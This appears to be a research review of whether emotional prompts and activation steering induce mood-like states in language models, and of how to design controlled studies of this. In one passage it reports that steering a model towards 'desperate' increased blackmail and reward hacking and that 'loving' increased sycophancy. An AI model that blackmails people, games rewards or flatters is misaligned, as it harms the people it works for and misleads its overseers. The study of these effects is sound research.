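The happiness question might prompt the model to play a role that lasts only as long as the exchange. Williams, following Dung and Thormann, calls this situational role-play and distinguishes it from role-play that results from training. On the training account, a model first learns to represent many characters, because predicting text often requires predicting what a particular kind of person would write. Later training refines one character, the helpful Assistant, and biases the model towards it. Any happiness the model then reports belongs to the Assistant character, even when nobody has asked the model to pretend.

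Rewording a question so that it no longer presupposes feelings should reduce situational role-play, but a model playing a trained persona should give similar answers to both versions. The persona's answers should instead change when researchers push the model towards a different character. Williams suggests comparing a philosopher with an estate agent, since the philosopher should be more pleased by an abstract debate. The studies Williams assesses did not include this test for pleasant or unpleasant states, but other researchers have found that changing the persona alters models' apparent beliefs and preferences.

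Beckmann and Butlin argue that a persona may have mental states and not merely portray them, even if the model's emotional responses depend on that persona. An actor playing a frightened character is a separate person who need not be afraid, but there may be no other subject behind the Assistant whose feelings differ from the ones on display. If so, it would be unsurprising for the states to change with the persona, because they would belong to it.

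Williams leans towards the role-play view because human personality seems to emerge from many processes, while a model's persona appears to depend on explicit representations in a fairly small part of its activation space. That looks more like a person keeping in mind the goal of playing a character, though Williams calls the argument far from conclusive. Someone who shares Beckmann and Butlin's view could agree about how the model stores its personas and still deny that this makes their states fictional. The disagreement is largely about what it takes for a state to belong to someone, so a change in an anxiety score cannot settle it.

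### Emotion inside the model

An emotional prompt can cause a general internal change only if the emotion in the text affects the model's activations, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to identify the emotion in Reddit comments from the activations of several Qwen and Llama models. The best probe on Qwen3-8B was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing among the seven categories (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral). The labels came from another Qwen model, not from people, which may have made the task easier for the Qwen models.

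Probes on the models' activations sometimes identified emotions more accurately than the models did when asked directly. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the probe was correct in 72 per cent of cases and the model's own answers in 51 per cent. A questionnaire can therefore miss emotional information that the model has processed. Zhang and Zhong also report that the initial emotional tone remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. But a model needs to represent a comment's emotion even to describe it accurately, so the models may only have recognised the mood of the text.

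Researchers at Anthropic went further and changed the activations themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. As Williams describes the method, they collected short stories in which a character experiences a particular emotion, with a separate set for each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and calculated an emotion vector for each one:

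emotion vector = average activation for that emotion's stories − average activation for the other emotions' stories.

The subtraction removes much of what the stories share and leaves a direction in the activations that tracks the emotion. The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, researchers varied only the number of milligrams of Tylenol that a user reported taking for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the activations moved along the dimension that tracks pleasantness. The user never said whether they were in danger or afraid, so the activations must have reflected something about the situation.

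The researchers then steered the model, which means strengthening or weakening a vector while the model runs. Strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goal. It also increased reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without properly doing it. Strengthening "loving" made the model more sycophantic. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not simply depend on whether the mood was good or bad.

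Steering shows that the vectors affect what the model does, including when nobody asks how it feels, but not whose emotion they represent. A novelist's decision to make a character desperate changes the dialogue, even though the novelist isn't desperate. An emotion vector could similarly represent the mood of whoever speaks next, and strengthening it would lead the model to write and act accordingly.

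Sofroniew and colleagues' other findings fit this interpretation. The vectors active when Claude expressed sadness in its usual voice were also active when a user asked it to play a sad character. The model used one set of representations for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, but it used the same two sets whether the speaker was the user, the Assistant or a character in a story. The researchers found no significant set reserved for the Assistant.

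This does not rule out that the Assistant has emotional states of its own. Williams notes that people, too, probably use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and for other people's. In a model, the difference between the two could lie in a later process that nobody has identified. For now, the vectors could be closer to beliefs about the emotions of the people and characters in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results do not show that models feel emotions as humans do, though they find the term "functional emotions" useful for explaining behaviour.

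The vectors also seem to track the emotion relevant at each point in the text. A human mood is supposed to last beyond the event that caused it, so a brief rise in an emotion vector during a sad story is not yet evidence of an induced mood.

### Choices when the words stay the same

A model that has just processed a sad story can always refer back to the words. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) changed the emotional content of a model's activations while keeping every visible word the same. They did this by altering the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token that the model uses when producing later tokens.

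They first had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, without any steering. Then they ran the finished text through the same model again. While it processed the passages about one of the zones, they added a vector built from the difference between passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The preference for the steered zone was

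*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone),

where *p* is the probability that the model assigned to each zone's name. Subtracting the value of *m* for the same text without steering gave the effect of the hidden change.

In five of the seven open-weight models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. Stronger steering generally had more effect, and steering in random directions had much less. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five, so the steering had not simply made one zone's name more likely to appear in any answer. They found no robust effect on the original question in the other two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

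The text was the same in every condition, which answers the objection that the models were only reading an emotional label in it. However, steering may have stored a hidden label, something like "bad place", alongside the zone, and the models could use that label later without being in a bad state themselves.

Berg and Kaiser found evidence for this when they rewrote the passages to describe visits by a woman called Maya. Steering her visits changed the model's own choice about as much as steering the model's own visits did, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 between the two effects in the three models tested. In a related experiment, steering also changed which zone the models predicted a third person, Sam, would choose, although Sam had never visited either. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a good or bad quality of the zone, available to anyone who has to choose.

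Berg and Kaiser also used saved versions of OLMo-2-32B to trace when the effect appears in training. It was nearly absent after the initial training on text and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The direction separating pleasant from unpleasant passages existed before this stage. One explanation is that preference training teaches a model to associate positive representations with the responses that people prefer. They accept that this may be true, but argue that animals also acquire preferences through reward, and that nobody takes this as a reason to deny that animals care about their own states.

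In a further experiment, researchers steered OLMo-2-32B and gave it a tool to remove the steering. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering and 7 per cent under random steering. In one reply, it called the tool while stating that it had no personal experiences. The model could see the text it had written under steering, so it may have been responding to its own gloomy words.

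Berg and Kaiser's results also don't show what an emotional prompt would do, because the researchers changed the model's activations directly. In the experiment with identical text, the model chose between the zones that they had given a positive or negative charge, whereas a mood should also affect judgments of things that didn't cause it, such as the price of a bicycle.

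## Whether effects of induced mood on behaviour replicate

Asking a model to price a bicycle after a sad story is a sensible test of mood only if sadness changes the prices people give. Researchers mostly borrow such outcomes from human experiments. In those experiments, inductions reliably change the mood people report, by 1.32 standard deviations on average in the review by Joseph and colleagues. Their effects on judgement, memory and choice are smaller and often fail to replicate.

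A strong effect on mood ratings is little guide to whether the induced mood will affect behaviour. In the job-interview study, feedback clearly changed mood ratings but left decisions unchanged. Anyone choosing a behavioural outcome should therefore check whether later studies have replicated the effect on that particular outcome.

### Sadness and prices

In 2004 Lerner, Small and Loewenstein reported that sad people would pay more for an object than people in a neutral mood, an effect that later papers call "misery is not miserly". Students in the sad group had watched a scene from *The Champ*, and the object was a set of highlighter pens. The result was surprising because several theories predict that people in a bad mood value everything less, including things they might buy.

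Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the experiment with new clips and a new object. They showed 111 students about 12 minutes of either *Steel Magnolias* or the nature documentary *Blue Planet*, and then a reusable water bottle. The students made 28 choices between the bottle and an amount of cash, which rose from $0.50 to $14. A student's price was the amount at which they switched to the cash. One choice, fixed in advance, determined what they took home, so a student who exaggerated the bottle's value to please the experimenter could lose money.

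The sad students' prices averaged $6.42 and the other students' $5.35, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in the original study. Sadness ratings, the manipulation check, averaged 4.43 for the sad students and 0.49 for the others on a scale from 0 to 8. That difference was 2.82 standard deviations, about seven times the difference in prices.

The effect held with a different film and object, which is encouraging, but the evidence is still thin. The new result only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.04), and Lerner was an author of both papers. Combining the two studies gave an effect of 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large. Garg and colleagues also expected the effect to shrink when they offered students popcorn and a drink, because they thought sad people buy things to make up for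 a sense of loss. The snacks made no detectable difference, so the reason for the effect remains unclear.

### Mood and life satisfaction

A question about life as a whole is hard to answer, and people may use their current feelings as a shortcut. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) tested whether mood influences the answer. In one experiment, 61 undergraduates vividly described a recent happy or sad event. In another, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days to vary their mood. Both methods influenced how happy and satisfied people said they were with their lives.

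Yap and colleagues later tested such effects nine times, sometimes copying an earlier study closely and sometimes changing the method. Each test had between 118 and 401 participants, for a total of 2,046. Most found no significant effect on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the earlier ones. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being*, an overview of how psychologists measure well-being, cites this work and three other studies as evidence that passing moods generally have only a slight influence.

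The original finding fares worse here than in the price case. This is also a reason not to trust a result just because it is plausible, since few people would be surprised that someone who has just described a sad event is gloomier about life.

### Mood, approach and avoidance

Some influential theories link good moods to approaching things and bad moods to avoiding them. Weber, Zorowitz and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of induced positive and negative affect on Pavlovian-instrumental interactions*, tested this with a game in which robots travelled down a conveyor belt into a scanner. For each type of robot, participants had to learn from the points they won or lost whether to press a key or do nothing. A coloured light showed whether they stood to win or lose points. People usually find it easier to learn to press for a reward or hold back to avoid a loss than to learn to hold back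 for a reward or press to avoid a loss. If the theories are right, a happy mood should make people more inclined to press, and a sad mood should make them more inclined to hold back.

Participants played three rounds with neutral videos in between, then three more with either a happy or a sad video before each. The researchers analysed data from 91 people in the first experiment and 335 in the second, which they had registered in advance. The videos changed reported mood in the expected direction both times. The usual bias towards pressing to win rewards and holding back to avoid losses also appeared in both samples, so the game could detect it. But happy and sad participants played the same way on average.

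The first experiment had only about a 43 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points in accuracy, so its null result was weak evidence by itself. The researchers sized the second to raise that chance to 80 per cent. They also repeated the analysis using only the first half of each round, in case the mood had worn off by the end, and still found no effect. These results make a sizeable average effect of happy and sad videos on this game unlikely, although Weber and colleagues note that participants made most of their choices after they had largely learned the answers. The experiments could therefore have missed a mood effect confined to the first 10 or 15 tries.

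### Mood and memory

Psychologists have relied on mood-congruent memory for decades, and measures based on it are now standard enough that researchers apply them to language models. But students in Perrig and Perrig's experiments recalled more words that matched a mood when they merely acted as if they were in it, which makes it harder to treat this effect as more dependable than the others.

A finding can replicate every time and still not be an effect of mood, if participants in every study draw on the same idea of how sadness affects thinking. For memory, repeated replication would therefore show that the pattern is real but not that mood produces it. The price effect has been tested less, but it is less exposed to this problem because a student acting sad could reasonably guess either that sad people pay more or that they pay less.

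### Small samples, moderators and weak inductions

Small samples are the simplest explanation for effects that shrink or disappear in later studies. With about 33 people in each group, as in the 2004 price experiment, a difference must be roughly half a standard deviation to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, a study of that size will usually miss it, and will overestimate it when the result is significant. Journals that prefer positive results then publish mostly overestimates. Yap and colleagues note that most earlier studies of mood and life satisfaction used small samples and that few researchers had tried to replicate them.

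Researchers who find no average effect often look for a moderator, a characteristic such as age or gender that changes the effect's size or direction. In Weber's second experiment, women's bias tended to grow stronger after the sad videos and men's to grow weaker. Opposite reactions like these could cancel out and hide a real effect of mood. They could also be due to chance, because the team measured age, gender, depression, anxiety and several other traits, and testing more traits makes a chance finding more likely. No personality measure predicted the effect of the videos in the first experiment, but a measure of sensitivity to punishment did in the second. Weber and colleagues call these findings preliminary, which seems right until someone predicts one of them in advance and then finds it.

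The inductions may also be too weak. Weber and colleagues note that their videos changed mood less, and for a shorter time, than depression does. In the second experiment, the sad videos affected ratings less as the session went on. Weber and colleagues add that demand characteristics may have produced part of the change in ratings, so moods may have changed even less than participants reported. But weak inductions cannot explain everything, since the students in the bottle experiment reported a very large change in sadness and their prices changed only modestly.

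"Positive" and "negative" may also be the wrong categories. Anger is unpleasant but tends to make people approach its target. Weber and colleagues cite an experiment by Mkrtchian and colleagues in which the threat of an electric shock strengthened people's tendency to hold back from losses. A null result for sadness therefore need not apply to fear, and a language-model study that pools unpleasant texts could average out effects that differ by emotion.

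### The Iowa Gambling Task in people and in models

In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks without being told how the decks differ. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because their penalties are large. The other two pay only $50 a draw but make money in the long run because their penalties are smaller. A player's score is the number of draws from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, usually calculated for each block of 20 draws.

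De Vries and colleagues predicted in 2008 that mood would matter in the second block, when players have a hunch about the decks but can't yet explain it. They expected happy people to trust the hunch and sad people to be more cautious. They showed 52 students a clip from either *The Muppet Show* or *Schindler's List*, presented as a separate study, and started the game immediately afterward. In the second block, the happy group scored 6.17 and the sad group 1.43, which means that happy players took between two and three more cards from the good decks. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (p < 0.04). They found no difference in the other blocks. An earlier study of 53 students had found a correlation of 0.35 between natural mood and the score in the same block.

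Those results are promising but come from small samples. Other research on the task is mixed, with some studies linking low mood to worse choices and others to better ones.

Ho, Zhu and colleagues adapted the experiment for models in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026). They first asked a model to imagine a scene that would make it feel a given emotion and to describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. One scene for anger described a friend losing a job to someone who had contributed nothing. The researchers then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and began the game, which they presented as a choice between four treasure chests.

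Leaving out the emotion word is an improvement on "You are angry", but it doesn't hide the emotion. Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95 per cent of the time. In the manipulation check, the model was told to rate the emotion expressed in the text and not its own, so the check could show only that the scenes expressed enough anger.

The main experiment used four fairly small models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each played in three set-ups. The simplest gave the model a list of its past results before every choice, the second had it write out its reasoning before choosing, and the third, called Reflexion, had it keep a short memory of lessons. The researchers ran each combination 18 times with anger and 18 times without. They compared four measures over the first 40 choices: the score in each of the two blocks, the total score and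 the profit.

Only two of the 48 comparisons were significant, both for Qwen3-4B when it wrote out its reasoning. With a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. Anger therefore had no reliable effect on average.

That null result rules out more for some set-ups than for others. Ho and colleagues calculated the smallest difference they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting for each combination. For the two simpler set-ups, this was at most 4.6 points per block, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as the 4.7 points found in humans. For Reflexion, the set-up whose learning curve looked most like a person's, it was between 6.1 and 8.0 points, so a human-sized effect was more likely to be missed.

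The comparison with people is also loose because the human experiment compared happy players with sad ones, while these tests compared models given an angry story with models that played the game without a story. Any difference could therefore come from having a story in the context rather than from its anger. This is a real concern because Coda-Forno and colleagues' neutral texts increased biased answers about as much as their anxious ones did.

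After finding no general effect, Ho and colleagues looked at how the models played. In the simplest set-up, anger made both Qwen models try fewer decks in the first ten rounds, by 0.85 and 0.87 standard deviations, and made GPT-oss-20b and Llama try more, by 0.33 and 0.56. Anger also changed when some models first chose the same deck three times in a row. This happened about 11 rounds earlier in Qwen2.5-7B (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003) and later in GPT-oss-20b (d = 0.85).

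The Qwen2.5-7B result is too strong to attribute easily to chance, even given the number of combinations the researchers examined. But it doesn't show how anger affects language models in general, because the effect reversed direction in another model. Settling early on a deck also didn't lead consistently to better or worse scores later. In GPT-oss-20b with Reflexion, a bad first block hurt the angry runs more than the others, which Ho and colleagues interpret as anger making the model less sensitive to penalties. This pattern was significant in only one model, and the researchers found it while searching for conditions under which anger might matter. It deserves the same weight as the gender difference in Weber's experiment.

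### Emotional sentences and test accuracy

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on the early claims that emotional sentences improve or damage a model's performance. They put short sentences expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests. The tests covered school mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of harder reasoning problems. The three main models answered with and without the emotional sentence, at temperature 0.

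Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the mathematics test, where the paper gives exact figures for four models, DeepSeek scored 94.97 per cent without an emotional sentence and between 94.62 and 95.42 with one. The largest change for any model was a fall of 1.8 points, when GPT-OSS received an angry sentence. Rewording the question reduced accuracy much more. With surprise as the emotion, rewording lowered accuracy to between 86.7 and 88.4 per cent in all four models. A researcher who rewrites a whole question in an emotional style could easily mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of emotion.

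Results varied most on the social questions, where one might expect emotional context to matter because they are about what people intend and feel. Even on these questions, no emotion was consistently best, and the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

To check whether GPT-4o's style was responsible, the researchers had four graduate students write sentences for a set of medical questions. On the 219 questions they could score, the students' and GPT-4o's sentences gave similar accuracy. In a further test, a small program trained to pick an emotion for each question generally did better than the average of the fixed emotions, so the small changes may contain some usable pattern. But the program was trained to find whichever sentence gets the right answer, and it could do that even if the sentences didn't put the model in a mood.

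These results are evidence against emotional wording as a general way to change accuracy. They don't directly refute EmotionPrompt, whose sentences mostly encouraged the model or stressed the importance of the task. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of mood, since a sad person can usually still do arithmetic.

### Word tests on steered models

Memory and word choice are closer to what psychologists expect a mood to change. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts, further training or vectors added to the activations to push models towards emotions such as anger, joy and sadness. They then asked the models to name their current emotion from a list, complete ambiguous word fragments and recall words from a list of positive and negative words. They scored the words by how far their emotional tone was from the target emotion, so a lower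 score means a closer match.

The self-reports often didn't match the scores for the words. When given a plain instruction, Llama-3.1-8B named the target emotion every time, and its words scored 0.59. When one kind of vector was added to every layer, it named the target only 1.7 per cent of the time, yet its words scored 0.58. Part of the gap may be because the vectors impaired the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that adding vectors to every layer disrupted even simple tasks.

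Stronger wording in the prompt, such as "intensely" instead of "slightly", made the models' prose sound more emotional but did not bring their words closer to the target. The best score, 0.50, came from prompts that included emotional examples or a description based on them. Those prompts also contained emotional words that a model could reuse without any change in its recall.

The main table has no word score for the model without steering, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them changed the score. The recall test also differs from the human version if the list is still in the model's context, because the model then doesn't have to recall the words from memory. It selects which words to repeat, and selecting gloomy ones is an obvious way to sound sad.

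### When a model knows the published result

If a model valued a water bottle more highly after a sad story, as the students in the price experiment did, the story might have changed the model's state. The model might also have learned that sad people spend more, from the research or from what people have written about shopping to cheer themselves up. The 2004 article was the second most cited of those *Psychological Science* published that year, so its conclusion probably appears many times in a model's training data. Reproducing a famous human finding is therefore weaker evidence of a mood in a model than it would be in a new group of people.

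Comparing a model with itself does not remove this problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to distort their comparisons, because each model answered the same questions under every kind of steering. This controls for memorised answers, which would stay the same in all conditions, but not for knowledge of how angry or joyful people behave, which a model can apply differently in each condition.

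Failed replications can help show whether a model is reproducing people's behaviour or a common belief about it. A model that has learned the 1983 result, or the belief behind it, should give much lower life-satisfaction ratings after a sad story. People in the larger studies mostly did not, so a large effect in a model would match the belief better than the behaviour.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues expected anger to increase prejudice, as it does in some human experiments. Steering a model towards anger hardly changed its scores on tests of bias, while steering it towards joy made bias worse. A model that was only reproducing published findings should have become more biased when steered towards anger, so knowledge of the literature is a poor explanation for the result. The result doesn't establish that the model had a mood, though, because adding a vector may disturb a model in ways unrelated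 to emotion.

The gambling results fit neither explanation well. The models didn't reproduce the published human pattern, perhaps because the treasure chests disguised the task, because the models were too small to have learned the finding, or because nothing linked the unfair dismissal to the choice of chests. At least the null result can't be explained by the models copying published findings.

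### Choosing an outcome

A researcher planning a study of models should take the expected effect size from earlier work on the behaviour itself. If sadness changes the prices people give by about 0.4 standard deviations, a study designed around the much larger effect on mood ratings will be far too small, and a null result will be very weak evidence that the effect is absent. If the best evidence for an effect in people is a single small experiment, failing to find that effect in a model is not evidence that models differ from people.

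Prices are a reasonable outcome to measure in language models, because a sad story doesn't imply what a water bottle is worth and the human effect has replicated once with different materials. Life satisfaction is a poor choice, because later human studies found little effect and a first-person account of misery in the prompt practically states the answer. Word recall is somewhere in between. It has a long history in human research, but a model could easily show the effect just by matching the tone of its prompt.

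It also helps to change the published version of a task. Garg and colleagues replaced the pens with a bottle to see whether the effect held beyond one object. With a language model, using an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar way of asking for a price also makes the experiment harder to recognise. These changes can't hide the general idea that sad people spend more. To avoid that problem, a researcher needs an outcome that the model couldn't predict from the literature or common sense, but then there will be no human result to compare with.

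## Control conditions for an emotional-prompting study

A frightening story may change the price a model puts on a used bicycle, but the story differs from an empty prompt in more than emotion. It is also longer, has a topic, and may suggest which answer the researcher wants. A control condition removes one of these differences or measures how much it matters. Controls that compare one text or instruction with another mostly work for both people and language models, but controls that depend on hiding something from the participant are much less reliable with models.

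| Safeguard | What it helps to rule out in people | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral material | Effects of reading, effort or topic | Works, and allows closer matching |
| Placebo induction | Reports that follow from the instruction alone | Works, and probably reveals more than in people |
| Induction without emotion words | Answers taken from the wording | Prevents word matching but does not hide the emotion |
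| Hypothesis cues in both directions | Effects small enough for demand to explain | Suits prices better than mood scores |
| Simulating subjects | Results that the cues alone could produce | Works, but the inference is weaker |
| Cover story | Guessing the purpose | Unreliable |
| Suspicion probe | Participants who saw through the study | Fails as a way to exclude runs |
| Physiological measures | Faked reports | Internal activations are a partial substitute |

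### Matched neutral text

In human studies, the neutral condition measures the effects of reading and concentrating without the emotion. Psychologists have often matched it poorly to the emotional condition, as Velten did when he used facts about Utah. Emotional-prompting studies have used a vacuum cleaner manual and facts about mammoths, which have little in common with a frightening first-person story. Ho and colleagues paired each angry run of the gambling game with a run that had the same payoffs, feedback and number of rounds, but no story.

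Text allows much closer matching than film. A researcher can turn a car accident into an uneventful drive with the same narrator, road and passengers, keep the token counts about equal, and put both versions in the same place in the prompt. Some differences in content will remain. Someone who has just wrecked a car has a practical reason to pay more for a bicycle, so the researcher should set the frightening event somewhere else or ask for the price of something unrelated to transport.

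A condition with no text is also worth keeping. In two of the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, scores fell after neutral text. Without a no-text condition, the researchers would have mistaken that fall for a rise after anxious text.

The format of the questions must also stay the same in every condition. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models make 25 decisions about dividing points and measured how consistent the choices were. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were less consistent when all 25 decisions were in one prompt than when they were asked for one at a time. Offering a list of options instead of an open question also made those two models less consistent, and it changed the answers of all four in about half of a set of economic games. A researcher who changes the format along with the story could easily mistake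 an effect of the format for an effect of emotion.

### Placebo induction

Finegan and Seligman's placebo groups read neutral statements with an instruction to feel good or bad, and reported much the same mood whichever instruction they received. A researcher can build a placebo induction for a model by adding a sentence such as "Feel as anxious as you can while you answer" after the text about the uneventful drive. The full induction adds the same sentence after the text about the accident. If the placebo raises the anxiety score above the level for neutral text alone, the instruction caused the rise.

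A model may well respond to the placebo more than Finegan and Seligman's participants did. People can find it absurd to feel miserable about plain facts, but developers train models to carry out odd requests. In the study by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, a plain instruction was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B name the target emotion every time.

Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, observed that subjects tend to do what they are told, and that demonstrating this "would prove little". A placebo consisting of a single sentence of instruction is still useful for comparison. If a long, vivid story raises the score no more than that sentence does, the score is no evidence that the story induced a mood.

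Many emotional prompts don't tell the model to feel anything, but a frightening story just before an anxiety scale may act as an implied instruction to feel anxious. To separate the effect of the story from that of an explicit instruction, the researcher needs four conditions, with a neutral story and a frightening story each presented with and without the instruction.

The instruction may also change how often the model refuses to answer. If half the placebo runs end in refusals and the researcher drops them, the remaining runs are no longer a fair comparison. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that only four reported the proportion of invalid answers.

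### Inductions without emotion words

Some experimenters show participants a film and say nothing about feelings, because naming the target mood would give away the study's purpose. Emotion words cause a simpler problem with models. If the story and the questionnaire both contain "tense" and "worried", the model can answer by matching the words. Rewriting the story without those words removes this explanation for the model's answers and has little downside.

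The rewritten text may no longer convey the right emotion, though, and a text that is only unpleasant is a poor test of a prediction about anger. Ho and colleagues had six fairly small models write scenes for happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety without naming the emotion. The models then rated the scenes for pleasantness, from −1 to 1, and arousal, from 0 to 1. On these two scales, the happy scenes were on average 0.85 from a neutral point, the angry scenes 0.76, the anxious scenes 0.72 and the sad scenes only 0.52. Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini gave some angry and sad scenes nearly the same rating, and the researchers left both models out of the gambling experiment.

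The emotion is also still easy to recognise when the emotion words are removed. Ho and colleagues framed each scene as the model's own words, partly to avoid replies such as "I do not have emotions", and this framing suggests that the feeling is supposed to be the model's own. Presenting the same scene as an ordinary passage would show how much the framing contributes.

### Hypothesis cues in both directions

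Random assignment does not protect an experiment from demand characteristics, because participants can infer from the treatment itself what the experimenter expects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed a way to estimate how large this bias could be. They deliberately push participants' answers up and down and measure how far the answers move. If open pressure has little effect, the accidental pressure in an ordinary study probably matters little too.

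de Quidt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which a person decides how much of $10 to share. Suppose someone would naturally give $4 in either of two versions. In one version, they think the researcher wants generosity and give $5. In the other, they think the researcher wants selfishness and give nothing. The experiment then shows a $5 effect when the true effect is zero.

Seven online experiments tested the method with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks. A weak cue told people, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. The researchers could honestly tell one group "more" and the other "less" because they expected each group to follow its cue. A strong cue told people they would "do us a favor" by responding in the stated direction. Average responses to upward and downward weak cues differed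 by about 0.13 standard deviations. With strong cues, the difference averaged 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06, depending on the task.

For each condition, let *a* be the answer without any wish to please, *a*⁻ the average answer after a downward cue and *a*⁺ the average after an upward one. The method assumes that

*a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺.

If 1 stands for the frightening story and 0 for the neutral one, the story's true effect then lies within these limits:

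*a*₁⁻ − *a*₀⁺ ≤ *a*₁ − *a*₀ ≤ *a*₁⁺ − *a*₀⁻.

Suppose that after the neutral story, a model prices the bicycle at $95 with a downward cue and $105 with an upward cue. After the frightening story, the prices with the same cues are $88 and $98. The story's effect then lies between $88 − $105 = −$17 and $98 − $95 = +$3. Since that range includes zero, demand could account for the whole effect. When de Quidt and colleagues applied the method to the effect of performance pay on effort, even the strong cues gave a range that excluded zero.

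The limits hold only if the added cue is at least as convincing as the cues already in the study. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, participants believe that the study's own cue is reliable with probability *s* and that the added cue is reliable with probability *c*. If the study's cue points up and the added cue points down, their belief about what the researcher wants, from −1 for a low answer to 1 for a high one, is

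(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *sc*).

This falls below zero only if *c* exceeds *s*. A frightening story makes a high anxiety score such an obvious answer that one sentence predicting a low score may not outweigh it. Nothing in the story indicates what a bicycle is worth, so a weak cue is more likely to set valid limits on the price.

The cue must also not change the natural answer. Stating that the text should make readers anxious could add to the emotional content, so a cue for the bicycle experiment should mention only the price.

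Cues can also backfire. Woodley and colleagues describe a study by Seetahul and Greitemeyer in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought researchers wanted to link it to the games. If a model reacts this way, the upward cue lowers its answer and the limits are wrong. The researcher can check for this by running each prompt in separate conversations with an upward cue, a downward cue and no cue.

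It is also worth checking whether the cues changed what the model thinks the hypothesis is. In Woodley and colleagues' money-sharing game, only 14 per cent of people without a cue thought the researchers expected large gifts, so the downward cue had little room to lower that share, which fell to 7 per cent. A weak response to a cue may mean that it repeated what participants already believed.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough in human experiments and that the limits help when doubts remain. That judgement rests on evidence that demand affects people only modestly, so it doesn't carry over to models. Just naming the Asch experiment made gpt-oss-120B go along with the group's wrong answers most of the time, and cues that powerful would produce very wide limits. A model may treat a request to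 "do us a favor" much like an instruction. In that case, strong cues show how far a model can change its answer on request, but reveal little about how much an ordinary prompt changes it.

### Asking a separate copy to predict the result

Orne used simulating subjects in hypnosis research because a cover story is hard to maintain there. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Demand characteristics in psychological research* gives pain relief as an example, since the hypnotist's suggestion reveals what the experiment is about. Orne chose people who respond little to hypnosis and asked them to act as if they responded strongly. The experimenter testing them did not know how responsive they were. The simulators' behaviour shows what someone can produce from the cues without being hypnotised. *The simulation of hypnosis* (Orne, 1971) discusses which conclusions this design supports.

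The researcher can describe the study to the same model in a new conversation and ask how another copy of it would answer. Schulz and Scheuber did something similar when they asked models to predict a healthy adult's anxiety scores. If the predictions match the change in the bicycle's price, the model could have produced that change from general knowledge about frightened people or about experiments.

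Orne could choose simulators who were unlikely to become hypnotised, but no copy of a model is known to be less responsive than another. A copy that reads the frightening story to make its prediction may undergo any change the story causes. To reduce this problem, the researcher can give some copies the full story and others a dry summary, such as "a first-person account of a car accident, about 150 words long". If the copies given the summary predict the result correctly, the model did not need the emotional text to do so. If only the copies given the full story predict it correctly, they may have used details missing from the summary, or the story may have affected them too.

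A wrong prediction is informative only if the model can usually predict its own answers. The researcher should therefore also ask it to predict an ordinary effect, such as how a scratch on the frame would change the price. If the model predicts that effect well but misses the effect of the frightening story, that is some evidence that common knowledge doesn't explain the story's effect.

### Cover stories and suspicion probes

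A cover story gives participants a false purpose for the study so that they cannot act on the real one. By the early 1960s, students knew about the practice, and one told Orne, "Psychologists always lie!" Orne doubted that psychologists were as good at deceiving participants as they believed, and warned that the story may fool only the experimenter.

Cover stories are even less dependable with models. A model may have been trained on descriptions of the original experiment, and standard questionnaire items are easy to recognise. Giving a false purpose also leaves the frightening story in the context, where the model can still use it to choose an answer. Because the cover story adds text to the prompt, it needs its own control.

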